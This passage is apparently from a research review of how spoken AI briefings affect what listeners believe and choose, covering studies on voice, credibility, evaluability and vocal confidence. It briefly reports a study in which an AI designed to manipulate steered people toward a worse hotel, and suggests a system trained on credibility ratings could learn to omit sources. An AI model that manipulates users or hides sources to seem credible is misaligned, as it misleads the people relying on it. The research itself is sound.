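Mariadassou and colleagues attribute part of the effect to urgency. Speech vanishes as people hear it, which may increase their need for closure, the wish to settle a question and stop thinking about it. Following the recommendation settles the question quickly.

The researchers showed some people a written recommendation in which each word disappeared shortly after it appeared. According to Reese, these readers were as likely to follow the advice as people who heard it. Ordinary text therefore seems to have less influence than speech because it stays on the screen.

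In the riddle experiment, readers who saw one phrase at a time still did better than listeners, but they chose when to move on. Here the text disappeared automatically, so readers could neither look back nor control the pace, and the study found no difference between text and speech. Hearing advice instead of reading it may matter little when the text is equally fleeting, at least when the task is to accept or reject the advice. But failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than finding one, and the tasks in the two experiments were very different.

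The vanishing words show that transience matters, but not that urgency is the reason. Text that disappears is also harder to remember and to check against the alternatives. Someone who has lost track of the options may fall back on the recommended one without feeling rushed.

Giving people time before they choose could help separate these explanations. A pause should weaken the effect if urgency is the cause, but leave it unchanged or strengthen it if memory is. Levav expects a recommendation to lose influence with time, but participants in these experiments always chose soon after receiving one.

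In six unpublished experiments, Liu, Munz and Barnea found that people accepted a default option more often when they answered aloud than when they clicked. Speaking made them feel more time pressure, and the effect weakened when they had to wait briefly or switch on the microphone themselves. This matters for live voice agents, which, unlike recorded briefings, can ask for a spoken answer. A manager who has just heard about supplier B may have to answer "Shall I place the order?" aloud, and even a few seconds of silence can feel awkward.

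### More recommended items, and more decisions put off

*Not-so Easy Listening* (Munz and Morwitz, 2020) offers a different explanation for why listeners choose recommended items. Across fifteen experiments on shopping by voice, listeners had more trouble than readers telling the options apart. They chose the recommended item more often, but also put off choosing more often. Munz and Morwitz attribute both results to the difficulty of comparing options by ear, which places more demand on working memory, the ability to hold a small amount of information in mind while using it.

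Urgency alone would not predict more postponed decisions, because someone in a hurry to settle a question should settle it. The conflict may come partly from the choices on offer. The poster describes no option of choosing nothing, so people who couldn't tell the products apart had to pick one anyway. Invented figures show how much this could matter:

| Group of 100 people | Chose the recommended item | Chose another item | Put off choosing |
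|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Listeners | 45 | 25 | 30 |

Here only five more listeners than readers buy the recommended item. But among people who made a choice, its share is 64% for listeners (45 of 70) and 50% for readers (40 of 80). If the researcher removed the third column and the undecided people split in the same proportions as everyone else, the effect would grow from 5 percentage points to 14. Some of the apparent persuasive effect of speech could therefore be confusion.

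Which of these happens may depend on the manager's deadline. A manager who can wait may ask for the written report, which takes time but could reveal the missing warranty terms. If an answer is due by noon, the manager may follow the agent's recommendation because there is nothing better to go on.

### Are 20,000 entries a lot?

Comparing by ear is harder for some kinds of information than for others. People can tell that "brand new" is a good thing to hear about a dictionary, but "20,000 entries" means little to someone who doesn't know how many entries other dictionaries have. Psychologists use the term evaluability for how easily people can judge a piece of information without comparing it with something else.

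Hsee (1996) asked people to value two second-hand music dictionaries. Dictionary A had 10,000 entries and was like new, while Dictionary B had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one of them offered an average of $24 for A and $20 for B, since anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect. People who saw both offered $19 for A and $27 for B, because they could see that A had half as many entries. Hsee, Loewenstein, Blount and Bazerman (1999) review many studies with similar reversals and explain them in the same way.

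A listener who hears about both dictionaries falls between these two groups, because they have to remember the first dictionary's 10,000 entries to compare them with the second's 20,000. As this account predicts, Munz and Morwitz found that the reversal between judging options alone and judging them together was weaker when people heard the options than when they read them.

Munz's *When a Voice Guides Our Choice* describes results from a later working paper with Morwitz, which involved more than 4,000 people. In one study, participants learned how much of each ingredient a multivitamin contained and whether that amount met a recommended benchmark. Readers quickly saw whether the vitamin was better or worse than the benchmark. Listeners had trouble keeping the details straight, and they rated good vitamins lower and bad ones higher than readers did.

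Another study asked people to reorder snack bars. The bar they had bought before was unavailable, and the shop offered a substitute with larger bars, better nutrition and higher customer ratings. Most readers accepted the substitute, but listeners were significantly less likely to. Munz suggests that listeners struggled to take in how much better the substitute was. A manager considering supplier B is in a similar position, because the current supplier's terms are in the manager's memory and not in the briefing. If the same effect occurs, the manager may hear a sound case for the better supplier and still stay with the worse one. This would be too little reliance on the advice, and a test that counted only how often managers followed bad advice would not detect it.

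Munz's article gives no effect sizes. The later paper may share experiments with the earlier one, since a 2022 version, *Sound Judgment*, has the same entry in the paper repository SSRN as *Not-so Easy Listening*. Counting the two papers as independent evidence would be a mistake. Munz (2026) still listed the latest version as a working paper in January.

### Listeners who paid for upgrades

In *Splurging with Alexa* (Park, Han and Sela, 2026), people who shopped through a voice assistant bought more upgrades than people who used a screen. This makes it less likely that the snack-bar result reflects a general wariness of spending or switching among listeners. In one experiment, 218 students imagined ordering an iPad and chose between 14-day shipping for $2.75 and 2-day shipping for $11.75. Of those who used a voice assistant, 51.9% chose the faster shipping, compared with 23.8% of those who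 had the same dialogue with a text chatbot and 23.2% of those who used a web page.

Another experiment, with 234 students, helps to explain why. The offer was a standard box of chocolates for $20.99 or a luxury box, with flavors such as hazelnut with gold flakes, reduced from $36.99 to $34.99. The luxury box attracted 51.5% of those who heard the offer from Alexa and 35.0% of those who read it. Everyone then answered six multiple-choice questions about the prices and flavors. Listeners averaged 1.35 correct answers on the prices and readers 2.47, but both groups averaged 1.51 on the flavors. Listeners remembered what made the luxury box attractive as well as readers did, but remembered much less about what it cost.

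Evaluability could reconcile the chocolate and snack bar results. Gold flakes sound luxurious without any comparison, but buyers have to subtract one price from the other to see that the luxury chocolates cost $14 more. With the snack bars, the whole case for switching was a comparison. Listeners who miss comparisons would therefore buy the luxury chocolates too often and the better snack bars too rarely. However, the two studies were not designed to be compared, and they differ in many other ways.

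The effect seems to come from hearing the assistant rather than speaking to it. Park and colleagues found the effect again when people listened to the assistant and answered with a keyboard or mouse, but not when they read the offer and answered aloud. Most recorded briefings resemble the first setup, since the manager listens and then acts on a screen.

A live human voice didn't have the same effect. When 115 people chose shipping for earphones, 62.9% of those who used a voice assistant picked the faster option, compared with 39.5% of those who heard the same script from a person on a call (p = .046). These groups had 35 and 38 people, so a single different choice would have raised the p-value to about .08. But a further experiment with 191 people gave a similar result, with 45.3% for Alexa and 19.6% for a person (p = .004).

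This is hard to reconcile with Mariadassou and colleagues, who found that human voices increased compliance too. But their participants were following advice rather than judging a price, and didn't have a live conversation. Park and colleagues suggest that people find voice assistants rigid and prepare for misunderstandings, which leaves less attention for prices. If so, the effect may shrink with newer systems such as GPT-Live, which converse much more smoothly than the assistants in these experiments. Familiarity alone may not reduce the effect, since Park and colleagues mention an unreported study in which it was stronger among people with more experience of voice assistants.

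### When speech might help a recommendation and when it might hurt

Together, these experiments suggest that the effect of speech depends on the reason given for the recommendation. "Choose B, the only supplier that delivers overnight" may be more persuasive when heard than when read, because it gives the manager one option and one reason that needs no comparison. "Choose B, which has a defect rate of 0.4% and a lead time of 12 days" may be less persuasive when heard, because the manager has to remember the current supplier's figures.

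This remains conjecture, because none of these experiments gave listeners and readers the same recommendation with a self-sufficient reason in one version and a comparison in the other. It is also unclear what happens when a briefing contains both, as most do. The comparison's figures might weaken the recommendation, or the listener might give up on the figures and follow the recommendation. Mohsenin found something like the second response. When information was hard to process, consumers relied more on brand names and recommended options.

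Difficulty can't be the full explanation either, because Liu, Munz and Longoni attribute the credibility of spoken news to ease. Their listeners found the audio easier to take in than the text and mistook that ease for a sign of accuracy. Each explanation may hold for different material. A news story is easy to follow, while comparing two sets of figures requires listeners to remember both. A briefing that told a clear story about supplier B and then listed prices could be easy to believe and hard to check.

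### Stating the comparison outright

As a simple remedy, Munz and Morwitz had the voice state the difference between products instead of a figure for each, as in "this product has 10 more grams of protein than your previous choice". According to Munz, this helped listeners overcome the gap in memory, though the article doesn't give the size of the improvement. The remedy suits a spoken briefing well because it takes little time to say and an agent with both quotes can do the subtraction.

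It also moves a step of the reasoning from the listener to the agent. Suppose the current supplier charges $50,000 with delivery included, and supplier B quotes $45,000 but charges another $7,000 for delivery. The manager hears, "B is ten percent cheaper." That percentage leaves out delivery, which brings B's total to $52,000, or 4% more than the current supplier's. The manager might have noticed the error after hearing both prices and what they covered, but now has nothing to check the percentage against.

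People do follow bad comparisons from an AI. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings against manipulation in conversations with an AI. Half of the participants who got no warning chose the lower-rated, more expensive hotel that the AI was steering them toward, compared with 13% of those who got one type of warning during the conversation. The study did not compare speech with text, and its AI was manipulative by design, but an honest mistake in a comparison could lead a manager to the same kind of choice.

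Whether the remedy is worthwhile depends on how reliable the comparison is. Take the earlier example in which switching to B gains $40,000 if B is cheaper and loses $60,000 if it isn't, and let q be the chance that the stated comparison is right. Suppose that stating it outright makes 20 more managers in every 100 switch, whether it is right or wrong. The average change per manager is:

0.2 × [q × 40,000 − (1 − q) × 60,000]

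This is positive when q is above 0.6, the same break-even point as for the decision itself. But separate figures may let some managers catch an error. Suppose that with separate figures, 50% switch when B really is cheaper and 40% when it isn't, and that with the stated comparison 70% switch in both cases. The remedy then adds 20 correct switches per 100 managers when the comparison is right and 30 mistaken ones when it is wrong, so it breaks even when:

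q × 0.2 × 40,000 = (1 − q) × 0.3 × 60,000, which gives q ≈ 0.69

The percentages are invented, and Munz doesn't report a test with false comparisons, so the actual harm is unknown. The calculation shows that such a test would need to measure how many more people the wording persuades when the comparison is true and how many more when it is false.

A briefing can keep some of the protection by stating the price difference along with what the quote covers: "B quotes 45,000, which is 5,000 less than you pay now, but that leaves out delivery." This takes a little over six seconds to say at 150 words a minute, compared with two for "B is ten percent cheaper". The longer version only works if the agent noticed that the quotes covered different things. If it didn't, the manager needs both quotes, which are better shown on a screen.

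### From shopping to a long report

Most of these experiments used students or people recruited online, who chose cheap products immediately after a message of a few sentences. Reese notes that a longer and more complex message might not have the same influence. A two-minute briefing on a long report might contain several recommendations, each with its own figures, which would probably make them harder to compare. The effect on urgency is less predictable, because listeners hear the first recommendation well before the briefing ends.

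Length may also change what people notice. The American Marketing Association's *How Does Listening Versus Reading Alter Consumers' Interpretations of News* summarizes research in which listeners, who couldn't easily control the pace of a news story, paid more attention to its sensational, often negative details. In a supplier briefing, one vivid story about a late shipment could outweigh a year of good delivery figures. If an agent left the story out to avoid this, the listener could miss a pattern of late shipments.

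Managers have some protections that shoppers in an experiment lack. They often know what the current supplier charges, so they may be able to judge a price of "$45,000" without a comparison. They may also have to justify the choice to a finance department, and they seldom have to make a purchase of that size within seconds of a briefing. If the urgency explanation is right, speech should also lose much of its advantage when the transcript stays on the screen, because the words no longer disappear.

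Experienced professionals can also be influenced by a voice, however. In *The Sound of Intellect* (Schroeder and Epley, 2015), business students gave short pitches on why an employer should hire them, and professional recruiters who heard the pitches formed a better impression of the candidates than those who read them. The recruiters were judging the speaker's own abilities, for which a human voice may be relevant evidence, whereas a synthetic voice reading out an agent's findings is no evidence of how well the agent compared the quotes.

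## AI answers delivered with a voice

Most briefings state facts as well as make recommendations. A synthetic voice seems to make factual answers slightly more believable, even to people who can also read them on a screen. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 2,165 adults in the United States.

### Adding a voice to written answers

Participants clicked a button to ask 20 prepared questions about health, medications, careers, travel and cooking, such as where to find the world's tallest tree. The program looked like a chatbot but gave everyone the same fixed answers. About half only read the answers, while the others also heard a synthetic female voice say them.

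After each answer, participants rated how accurate it was and how risky it would be to rely on it if it was wrong. They also said whether they would check it against other sources. At the end, they rated the system's overall trustworthiness. The voice raised the accuracy ratings but had no significant overall effect on the other three measures.

The increase was small. The published coefficients imply that a typical participant had about a 33% chance of calling an answer "completely accurate" if they only read it, and 38% if they also heard it.

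The effect also varied by subject. The voice raised the odds of a higher accuracy rating by roughly 30% for health and cooking, 23% for travel, 15% for careers and 11% for medications. Participants considered errors about health and medications the riskiest, yet health had one of the largest increases and medications the smallest, so caution about risky subjects can't easily explain the pattern.

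Some of the variation may be noise. The paper gives a standard error of 0.004 for the voice's effect on accuracy ratings, but 0.03 and 0.04 for its effects on risk and checking. The first figure looks too small. Some people rate everything more generously than others, and the paper puts the variance of these personal differences at 2.44, which sets an approximate minimum for the standard error:

√(2.44 ÷ 2,165) ≈ 0.034

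The overall effect of 0.10 is still significant with a standard error of 0.034. The differences between subjects are less certain. If their standard errors are about 0.02, as in the paper's other two analyses, the smaller effect for careers could be due to chance.

*Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed data from 1,485 of the same participants. The voice effect was 0.11, with a more plausible margin of error, and was similar across age groups from 18 to 77. This supports the original calculation but isn't a replication, because the data are the same.

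Participants had the text in front of them, so the transience of speech can't explain why the voice raised their ratings. If a company puts a transcript on the screen, then, it may help people check a briefing but not remove the voice's influence. The experiment can't show how large that influence is for a manager who only listens.

The researchers also didn't measure reliance on wrong answers. They didn't compare correct answers with incorrect ones, and participants had nothing to decide. Rating a correct answer as more accurate may even reflect better judgment.

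### Whether listeners miss errors that readers catch

In *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, Gaiser and Utz (2024) compared accurate answers with false ones. In two experiments with 399 and 398 people in Germany, participants judged answers from an invented service called Yoursearch. One group believed it was a search engine and read each answer as a single search result. The other believed it was a smart speaker and heard Amazon's Alexa say the same words, with no text to read.

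Each participant got six answers, half of which contained false information. One false answer recommended feeding a wolf. The answers named a reputable source (such as an official authority), a less reputable one (such as a lifestyle magazine), or no source. Participants rated how authentic, believable and accurate each answer was, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 7.

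Listeners gave higher scores overall, by 0.22 points in the first experiment and 0.21 in the second. The gap was larger for the false answers:

| False answers | Readers | Listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 5.16 | 5.48 |
| Experiment 2 | 5.24 | 5.56 |

Both groups rated false answers less credible than accurate ones, but the gap was a little over a third smaller for listeners than for readers. This difference appeared in both experiments, so it is the best evidence here that people judge errors less critically when an assistant speaks. The effect is still small. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen listener would find a false answer more credible than a randomly chosen reader would about 57% of the time.

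Readers were hardly good at spotting errors either, since their average score for false answers was more than a point above the middle of the scale. Nobody asked participants to point out mistakes, so the scores don't show how many people noticed one. A rough estimate is possible for the second experiment, in which accurate answers averaged 5.84 for readers and 5.94 for listeners. Suppose that people who noticed an error scored the answer 3, and that everyone else scored it as they would an accurate one:

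readers: (5.84 − 5.24) ÷ (5.84 − 3) ≈ 21%

listeners: (5.94 − 5.56) ÷ (5.94 − 3) ≈ 13%

The choice of 3 is arbitrary. If people who noticed an error gave the lowest possible score, the shares would fall to about 12% of readers and 8% of listeners. Under either assumption, listeners catch fewer errors than readers, but most people in both groups miss them.

The two groups also thought they were using different kinds of service, which weakens the comparison. People may rate a search engine's answers lower because they expect advertising or unreliable websites, rather than because they read the answers. Participants in the first experiment rated the smart speaker itself as more credible than the search engine, but the difference was not significant in the second (p = .06).

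The voice itself may also account for part of the result. A voice suggests a speaker's age, gender and region, and listeners may find some speakers more believable than others. All the spoken answers came from Alexa, so the experiments can't separate the effect of speech from the effect of Alexa's voice.

### Answers with no source

Leaving out the source also affected readers and listeners differently, at least in the first experiment. These are the average credibility scores:

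| Source named in the answer | Readers | Listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Reputable | 5.65 | 5.80 |
| Less reputable | 5.30 | 5.40 |
| None | 5.37 | 5.79 |

In the first experiment, readers treated an answer with no source much like one from a poor source, while listeners treated it like one from a reputable source. In the second, listeners again gave answers with no source about the same score as those from a reputable source (5.91 and 5.81), but so did readers (5.58 and 5.60), and the overall difference between speech and text was not significant (p = .17). People may therefore overlook a missing source in text as well as in speech.

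A weak source can make a claim less credible than no source, which is a problem for spoken briefings. A manager may believe "B delivers in five days" more readily than the same claim credited to B's own website. A system trained on listeners' credibility ratings could therefore learn to leave out the source.

However, people sometimes notice missing information in speech. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* reports experiments in which people judged how likely they were to eat at a restaurant. When the restaurant's inspection grade was missing, they reacted more negatively if they learned about the restaurant from a conversation than from a Yelp-style listing. They were also more likely to mention the missing grade when explaining their judgment, especially after hearing a conversation with a pause.

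A conversation can draw attention to missing information. For example, a manager who asks a live voice agent about the warranty may notice that the reply doesn't properly answer the question. Most recorded briefings have no such exchange.

### Speech or conversation

A voice assistant also seems to be talking to the user, and this could affect belief even without sound. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effects of voice and conversation in two experiments with 556 and 666 people in the United Kingdom, reported in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*. Participants received the same text as an encyclopedia page, a video of a chatbot typing its answer, or a video of a voice assistant speaking.

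Half the answers contained between two and four errors. Some were factual, and others were contradictions that a careful person could catch without knowing the subject. One answer advised people who meet a wolf to make loud noises so that it wouldn't notice them. In *Hearing or Reading*, Utz describes another answer that listed the most common symptoms of appendicitis and then stated that about 80% of patients don't have the typical symptoms.

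The table shows how well people distinguished accurate answers from faulty ones, as measured by the difference in their credibility ratings.

| Comparison | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Voice and encyclopedia page | Worse with voice (p < .001) | Worse with voice (p = .008) |
| Voice and typing chatbot | Worse with voice (p = .02) | No significant difference (p = .67) |
| Typing chatbot and encyclopedia page | No significant difference (p = .21) | Worse with chatbot (p = .03) |

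Voice did worse than a static page both times, but worse than a text chatbot only once. The first comparison is more relevant to a company deciding between a spoken briefing and a written report. The advantage of text is less certain if the alternative to voice is an answer in a chat window.

Anderl and colleagues conclude that hearing an answer and getting it in a conversation both make errors harder to detect. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* offers some support for the claim about conversation. Its participants read health texts and found false ones more credible as part of a conversation with a language model than as an online article, although the two formats did not differ significantly in credibility overall.

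Pace could also explain the chatbot result. The chatbot's words appeared at the speed of the video, while the whole encyclopedia page was visible at once, so only the people with the page could read ahead or skim for contradictions. Testing a chatbot that shows its whole answer at once would help separate the effect of pace from that of conversation.

The researchers also asked participants whether they had looked anything up online during the experiment. About 7% said they had in each experiment (44 of 600 people in the first and 50 of 716 in the second), and the researchers excluded them from the results above. The share did not differ significantly between the three formats. Reported lookups are closer to real checking than stated intentions are, but with only about 15 such people per format in each experiment, only a large difference would have been detectable.

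Participants' general trust in a source was a poor guide to whether they believed its answers. They rated online encyclopedias as more trustworthy than chatbots or voice assistants, yet found the same information less credible on an encyclopedia page. A manager who claims not to trust voice assistants could therefore still believe an assistant's answer about supplier B.

### Does a voice seem more human?

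A common explanation for these results is that a voice makes a machine seem human, so people trust it as they would a person. The review *Why we believe chatbots* describes the Computers as Social Actors theory, which holds that people apply social rules to computers that behave like humans. In ordinary conversation, people usually assume that the speaker is trying to tell the truth.

Earlier research on cars seemed to support the explanation. The 2026 paper on age differences describes an experiment by Waytz and colleagues in which people trusted a self-driving car most when it had a name, a gender and a recorded human voice. Because the car had all three at once, the experiment can't show how much of the trust came from the voice.

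In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, participants who heard the voice rated the system as more human-like, but by less than one point on a scale that goes up to 25. People who found the system more human-like also tended to find it more trustworthy. But the voice did not significantly raise trustworthiness ratings, so the data don't show that voice increases trust by making the system seem more human-like.

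The link between human-likeness and trustworthiness may also come partly from the questionnaire. One of the five ratings that made up the human-likeness score ran from "incompetent" to "competent", and people who consider a system competent will probably trust it more whether or not it seems human. When Cohn and colleagues analyzed the ratings separately, the voice significantly raised only the competence and human-likeness ratings, not how natural, conscious or lifelike the system seemed. Neither increase remained significant after they accounted for education, race, ethnicity and gender.

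The explanation fits the difference between an assistant and an encyclopedia better than the difference between speech and text. In the experiments by Anderl and colleagues, people felt more as if they were dealing with an intelligent being when they used the chatbot or the voice assistant than when they read the encyclopedia page. But the voice assistant did not score significantly higher than the chatbot on this measure, and its averages were slightly lower in both experiments. If people believed the voice more than the chatbot in the first experiment, it probably wasn't because the voice seemed more human.

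Telling people that they are hearing a machine might not make them more careful. In *Voices of Authority?!* (2026), 60 people heard the same AI-generated educational podcast but were told different things about its origin. Those who knew that an AI had made it reported less need to check its facts. The study had no written version for comparison, but its result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people trust a voice because they think it belongs to a person. Some listeners may have expected an AI to know more.

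The evidence on ease of listening is also mixed. Liu, Munz and Longoni attributed the credibility of spoken news to how easy it was to take in, but Anderl and colleagues' participants found the voice harder to follow than either form of text. People who found the information easier to follow tended to believe it more, so the difficulty of listening should have made the voice less credible, but something else must have outweighed that effect.

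People in all three groups reported similar mental effort, which suggests that less thinking doesn't explain the difference. According to Gaiser and Utz, Ischen and colleagues even found that people did less cognitive processing with a text-based assistant than with a voice-activated one (*Is voice really persuasive?*, a 2021 conference talk). These findings don't settle the matter, because a listener may work hard just to follow the words and have little attention left for testing them.

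### Small studies and null results

In a 2026 experiment by Tessitore et al., people used ChatGPT by text or by voice for story-based tasks and then answered nine questions about trust. Those who used voice reported more trust in technological systems generally (p = .019). The two groups did not differ significantly in how truthful, useful and easy to use they found ChatGPT, or in how much they doubted its accuracy.

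The positive result may be due to chance. If voice had no effect and the nine questions were independent, the probability that at least one would produce a p-value of .019 or lower would be:

1 − 0.981⁹ ≈ 0.16, or 16%

The null results are weak evidence that voice makes no difference. If the experiment compared two equal groups, the reported effect of 0.59 standard deviations and its p-value imply about 66 participants. An experiment would need about 500 to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.25 standard deviations, the size of the overall difference that Gaiser and Utz found. The abstract's conclusion that trust depends less on the channel than on the quality of the system is therefore stronger than the data support.

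In *Trust by Interface*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) had 16 people look up health information with GPT-4 through a chat page, an Amazon smart speaker and a homemade robot. Each person used all three and could ask follow-up questions. The abstract reports higher trust in information from the text interface than from the others, but only the difference between text and the robot was significant (p = .024; for text and the smart speaker, p = .63).

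The interviews from that study are more informative than its averages. Several participants preferred text because they could compare information on the page. One explained, "I can see and go back to and refer to the information". Another admitted to doing other things while listening. People may therefore trust written answers more because they can check them, which would be a sensible reason. *Interface Matters* (2025), a longer study with 20 participants, reports that trust varied significantly between text, speech and a physical device, but its abstract doesn't specify which one participants trusted most.

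A study of messaging apps by Sundar and colleagues, as summarized by Gaiser and Utz, also found no significant difference in credibility between audio and text messages, though people found video messages more credible than either. This is evidence against the general claim that people find speech more credible than text, but it is weaker evidence against that claim for AI assistants, because the messages did not come from one.

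### Voice and calibration in 2026

Most of these experiments measured belief. Two papers from 2026 address calibration instead, though neither provides firm evidence.

Shi and Xue (2026), in *Voice Modality, Engagement, and Trust Calibration in Human-AI Co-Creation*, report a pilot study from research still in progress. People used either voice or text to work with an AI on tasks that had set rules. Voice significantly lowered the quality of their work. It also widened the gap between trust and performance, but only "directionally", meaning that the difference went the way the researchers expected but was not statistically significant. Expertise in the subject seemed to reduce both problems, again only directionally.

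The drop in quality may have come from speaking to the AI rather than from listening to its answers. Participants who used voice gave the AI more fragmented instructions, which could have led to worse work even if they judged its answers just as carefully. A manager who listens to a finished briefing gives no instructions, so the pilot applies more to live voice agents than to recordings.

Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Voice and Text Explainability*, reach the opposite conclusion about calibration, but they tested no people. They wrote a program that simulated how users might respond to explanations of an AI's output, and it produced 360 data points. Text did better on comprehension, defined as the information a user retains divided by the mental load. Voice did better on calibration error, which is the average distance between a user's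 trust T and the probability Q that the AI is correct:

calibration error = average of |T − Q|

More trust can raise or lower this error, depending on how much the listener already trusts the agent. Suppose an agent's claims are correct 70% of the time and a voice adds 10 percentage points to the listener's trust. If the listener's trust would otherwise be 60%, it rises to 70% and the error disappears. A listener who starts at 80% moves to 90%, which doubles the error from 10 points to 20.

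A simulation can favor voice simply because its simulated users start with too little trust. According to the paper, voice may also raise trust without making the AI more accurate, "producing a modest over-trust effect", which would increase the error for anyone already too trusting. The paper's result follows from the program's assumptions and is not evidence of how real listeners behave.

### The studies side by side

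The table lists the simulation and the studies that compared spoken and written answers from an AI or an assistant. None of them tested managers or other professionals acting on an agent's findings.

| Study | Who took part | Speech alone or with text | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Believing Anthropomorphism* | 2,165 US adults | With text | Ratings of accuracy, risk and trustworthiness; intention to check | Voice raised accuracy ratings only |
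| Cohn and colleagues, 2026 | 1,485 of the same people | With text | Mostly the same ratings, by age | Voice raised accuracy ratings across age groups |
| Gaiser and Utz, experiment 1 | 399 people in Germany | Alone | Credibility of accurate and false answers | Higher with voice, especially for false answers and those with no source |
| Gaiser and Utz, experiment 2 | 398 people in Germany | Alone | Same | Higher with voice, especially for false answers; source result not repeated |
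| Anderl and colleagues, experiment 1 | 556 people in the UK | Alone, in a video | Credibility of accurate and faulty answers | Errors affected ratings less with voice than with either form of text |
| Anderl and colleagues, experiment 2 | 666 people in the UK | Alone, in a video | Same | Errors affected ratings less with voice than on a static page; no significant difference from a chatbot |
| Tessitore et al. | Probably fewer than 100 people | Voice conversation with ChatGPT | Nine questions about trust | Higher general trust in technology; no difference in perceived truthfulness |
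| Sun and colleagues | 16 people at a research institute | Alone | Trust in health answers | No significant difference between speech and text |
| *Interface Matters* | 20 people | Speech interface | Trust in health answers | Trust varied between text, speech and a physical device |
| Shi and Xue | Pilot participants | Voice interaction | Quality of work; gap between trust and performance | Lower quality with voice; wider gap, but not significantly |
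| Rajhans and Khawarey | Nobody; 360 simulated data points | Simulated | Comprehension and calibration error | Text better for comprehension, voice for calibration |

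## How a confident tone affects belief

Adding a voice to an answer seems to raise belief only slightly, but the tone of the voice can also matter. "Supplier B is probably cheaper" can sound like a settled conclusion or a guess. When a colleague says it, the tone may show how sure they are. In a spoken briefing, software produces the tone, possibly without any information about the strength of the evidence.

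### What certainty sounds like

Researchers have often studied vocal certainty by recording people who speak confidently or doubtfully on request, then asking listeners how sure they sound, as Jiang and Pell did in *The Sound of Confidence and Doubt* (2017). Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021) summarize such work in *Listeners’ perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*. Doubtful speech is typically quieter and rises in pitch at the end, and it is often slower. Speech meant to be neutral can sound certain, so a plain reading voice may sound surer than intended.

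An actor who tries to sound certain may also sound dominant, which makes it hard to isolate the features that listeners take for certainty. Goupil and colleagues avoided this problem by using software to randomly change the pitch, loudness and timing within recordings of invented words. They played 880 pairs of these recordings to 20 French speakers. Both recordings in a pair had the same word and speaker, so only the delivery differed. In one session listeners chose the recording that sounded more certain, and in another, a week apart, the one that sounded more dishonest.

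The words that sounded certain had falling pitch at the end, extra loudness at the start and a faster pace. Average pitch made no significant difference. Listeners used almost the same features to judge honesty. Their judgments were fairly noisy, though. When the researchers repeated a pair without telling them, listeners gave the same answer about certainty 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

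The researchers then applied these patterns to new recordings. Of 20 French listeners, 17 rated the "certain" deliveries as significantly more certain than the doubtful ones, and English and Spanish speakers with no exposure to French responded the same way. Another 20 listeners heard the recordings as answers from poker players who might be bluffing. Eight of them took a doubtful delivery as a sign of lying, and seven took a confident delivery as one. A confident tone may therefore sound dishonest to a listener who already suspects a bluff.

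Most listeners couldn't explain what they were responding to. When asked directly, they disagreed about whether people speak faster or let their pitch fall when they feel certain. A manager may likewise find a briefing convincing without realizing that the tone contributed.

Synthetic speech can also sound more or less confident. For *Where's the uh, hesitation?* (2022), Kirkland, Lameris and colleagues generated eight sentences at three speeds and three pitch levels, with an "uh" at the start, in the middle or not at all. Thirty-five people rated them on a scale from very hesitant to very confident. An "uh" in the middle, as in "I think that's the more uh, accurate version", reduced perceived confidence the most. Slower and higher-pitched speech also sounded less confident, and the effects were roughly additive.

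The finding on pitch seems to conflict with Goupil and colleagues' result for average pitch. This may be because Kirkland and colleagues' software sometimes raised the average by making the pitch rise at the end of the sentence, and that rise itself sounds doubtful.

### Whether a persuasive voice works when people notice it

In *How the Voice Persuades*, Van Zant and Berger (2019) had people read a text aloud twice, once normally and once in a way that might persuade a listener. The words stayed the same, apart from a few slips. Other people then each heard one of the recordings.

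| Experiment | Listeners | What they heard | Result with normal voice | Result with persuasive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 713 | Review of a television | 5.01 out of 7 | 5.17 out of 7 |
| 2 | 1,104 | Review of a television | 4.78 out of 7 | 4.98 out of 7 |
| 3 | 1,086 | Description of a task they might do | 4.51 out of 7 | 4.86 out of 7 |
| 4B | 1,313 | Description of a task they could choose | 76% chose it | 81% chose it |

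The first three rows show how favorable listeners were toward the television or the task. All four differences were small but statistically significant, though the first only barely (p = .049). Even the third experiment, which had the largest difference in ratings, showed a modest effect. If its scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen listener who heard the persuasive voice would have been more favorable than one who heard the normal voice only about 58% of the time.

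People often resist a message when they realize that someone is trying to persuade them. In the first experiment, some listeners saw a notice that the manufacturer had paid the reviewer, and in the second, some speakers said they wanted to convince the listener. Both disclosures made people like the television less, but the persuasive voice still made them like it more, by about as much as it did without a disclosure. In the third, listeners who heard the persuasive voice were more likely to think it obvious that the speaker was trying to persuade them, but the voice still persuaded them. Asking speakers to write more persuasive words had no significant effect.

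Van Zant and Berger attribute the effect to speakers sounding more confident without sounding insincere. Listeners rated these speakers as more confident, and those who gave higher confidence ratings were also more favorable. But listeners gave the ratings after hearing the whole message, so some may have found the speaker confident because they already agreed.

Speakers who tried to persuade raised their volume and varied it more, and both changes predicted more favorable attitudes. But accounting for these changes reduced the standardized effect of the persuasive voice only from 0.10 to 0.09, so they explain little of it. Developers might therefore gain little persuasive power by copying only these two features, and checking a voice for them alone could miss most of what makes it persuasive.

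The next table compares these results with the features that made speech sound certain.

| Feature | Goupil and colleagues: more certain | Kirkland and colleagues: more confident | Van Zant and Berger: more persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch at the end | Falling | Not tested separately | No significant effect |
| Average pitch | No significant effect | Lower | No significant effect |
| Loudness | Louder at the start | Not tested | Louder and more varied |
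| Speed | Faster | Faster | No significant effect |
| Pauses | Not tested | No "uh" | No significant effect of silent pauses |

The last column is based on natural differences between recordings, which were often slight, so a feature with no detectable effect there could still matter when someone changes it sharply. For example, the fast sentences in Kirkland and colleagues' experiment were about 19% faster than the slow ones, while a manager who plays a briefing at 1.5 times normal speed makes it 50% faster. That may make the briefing sound more confident, although none of these experiments tested accelerated playback.

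### A shortcut for some listeners and a bias for others

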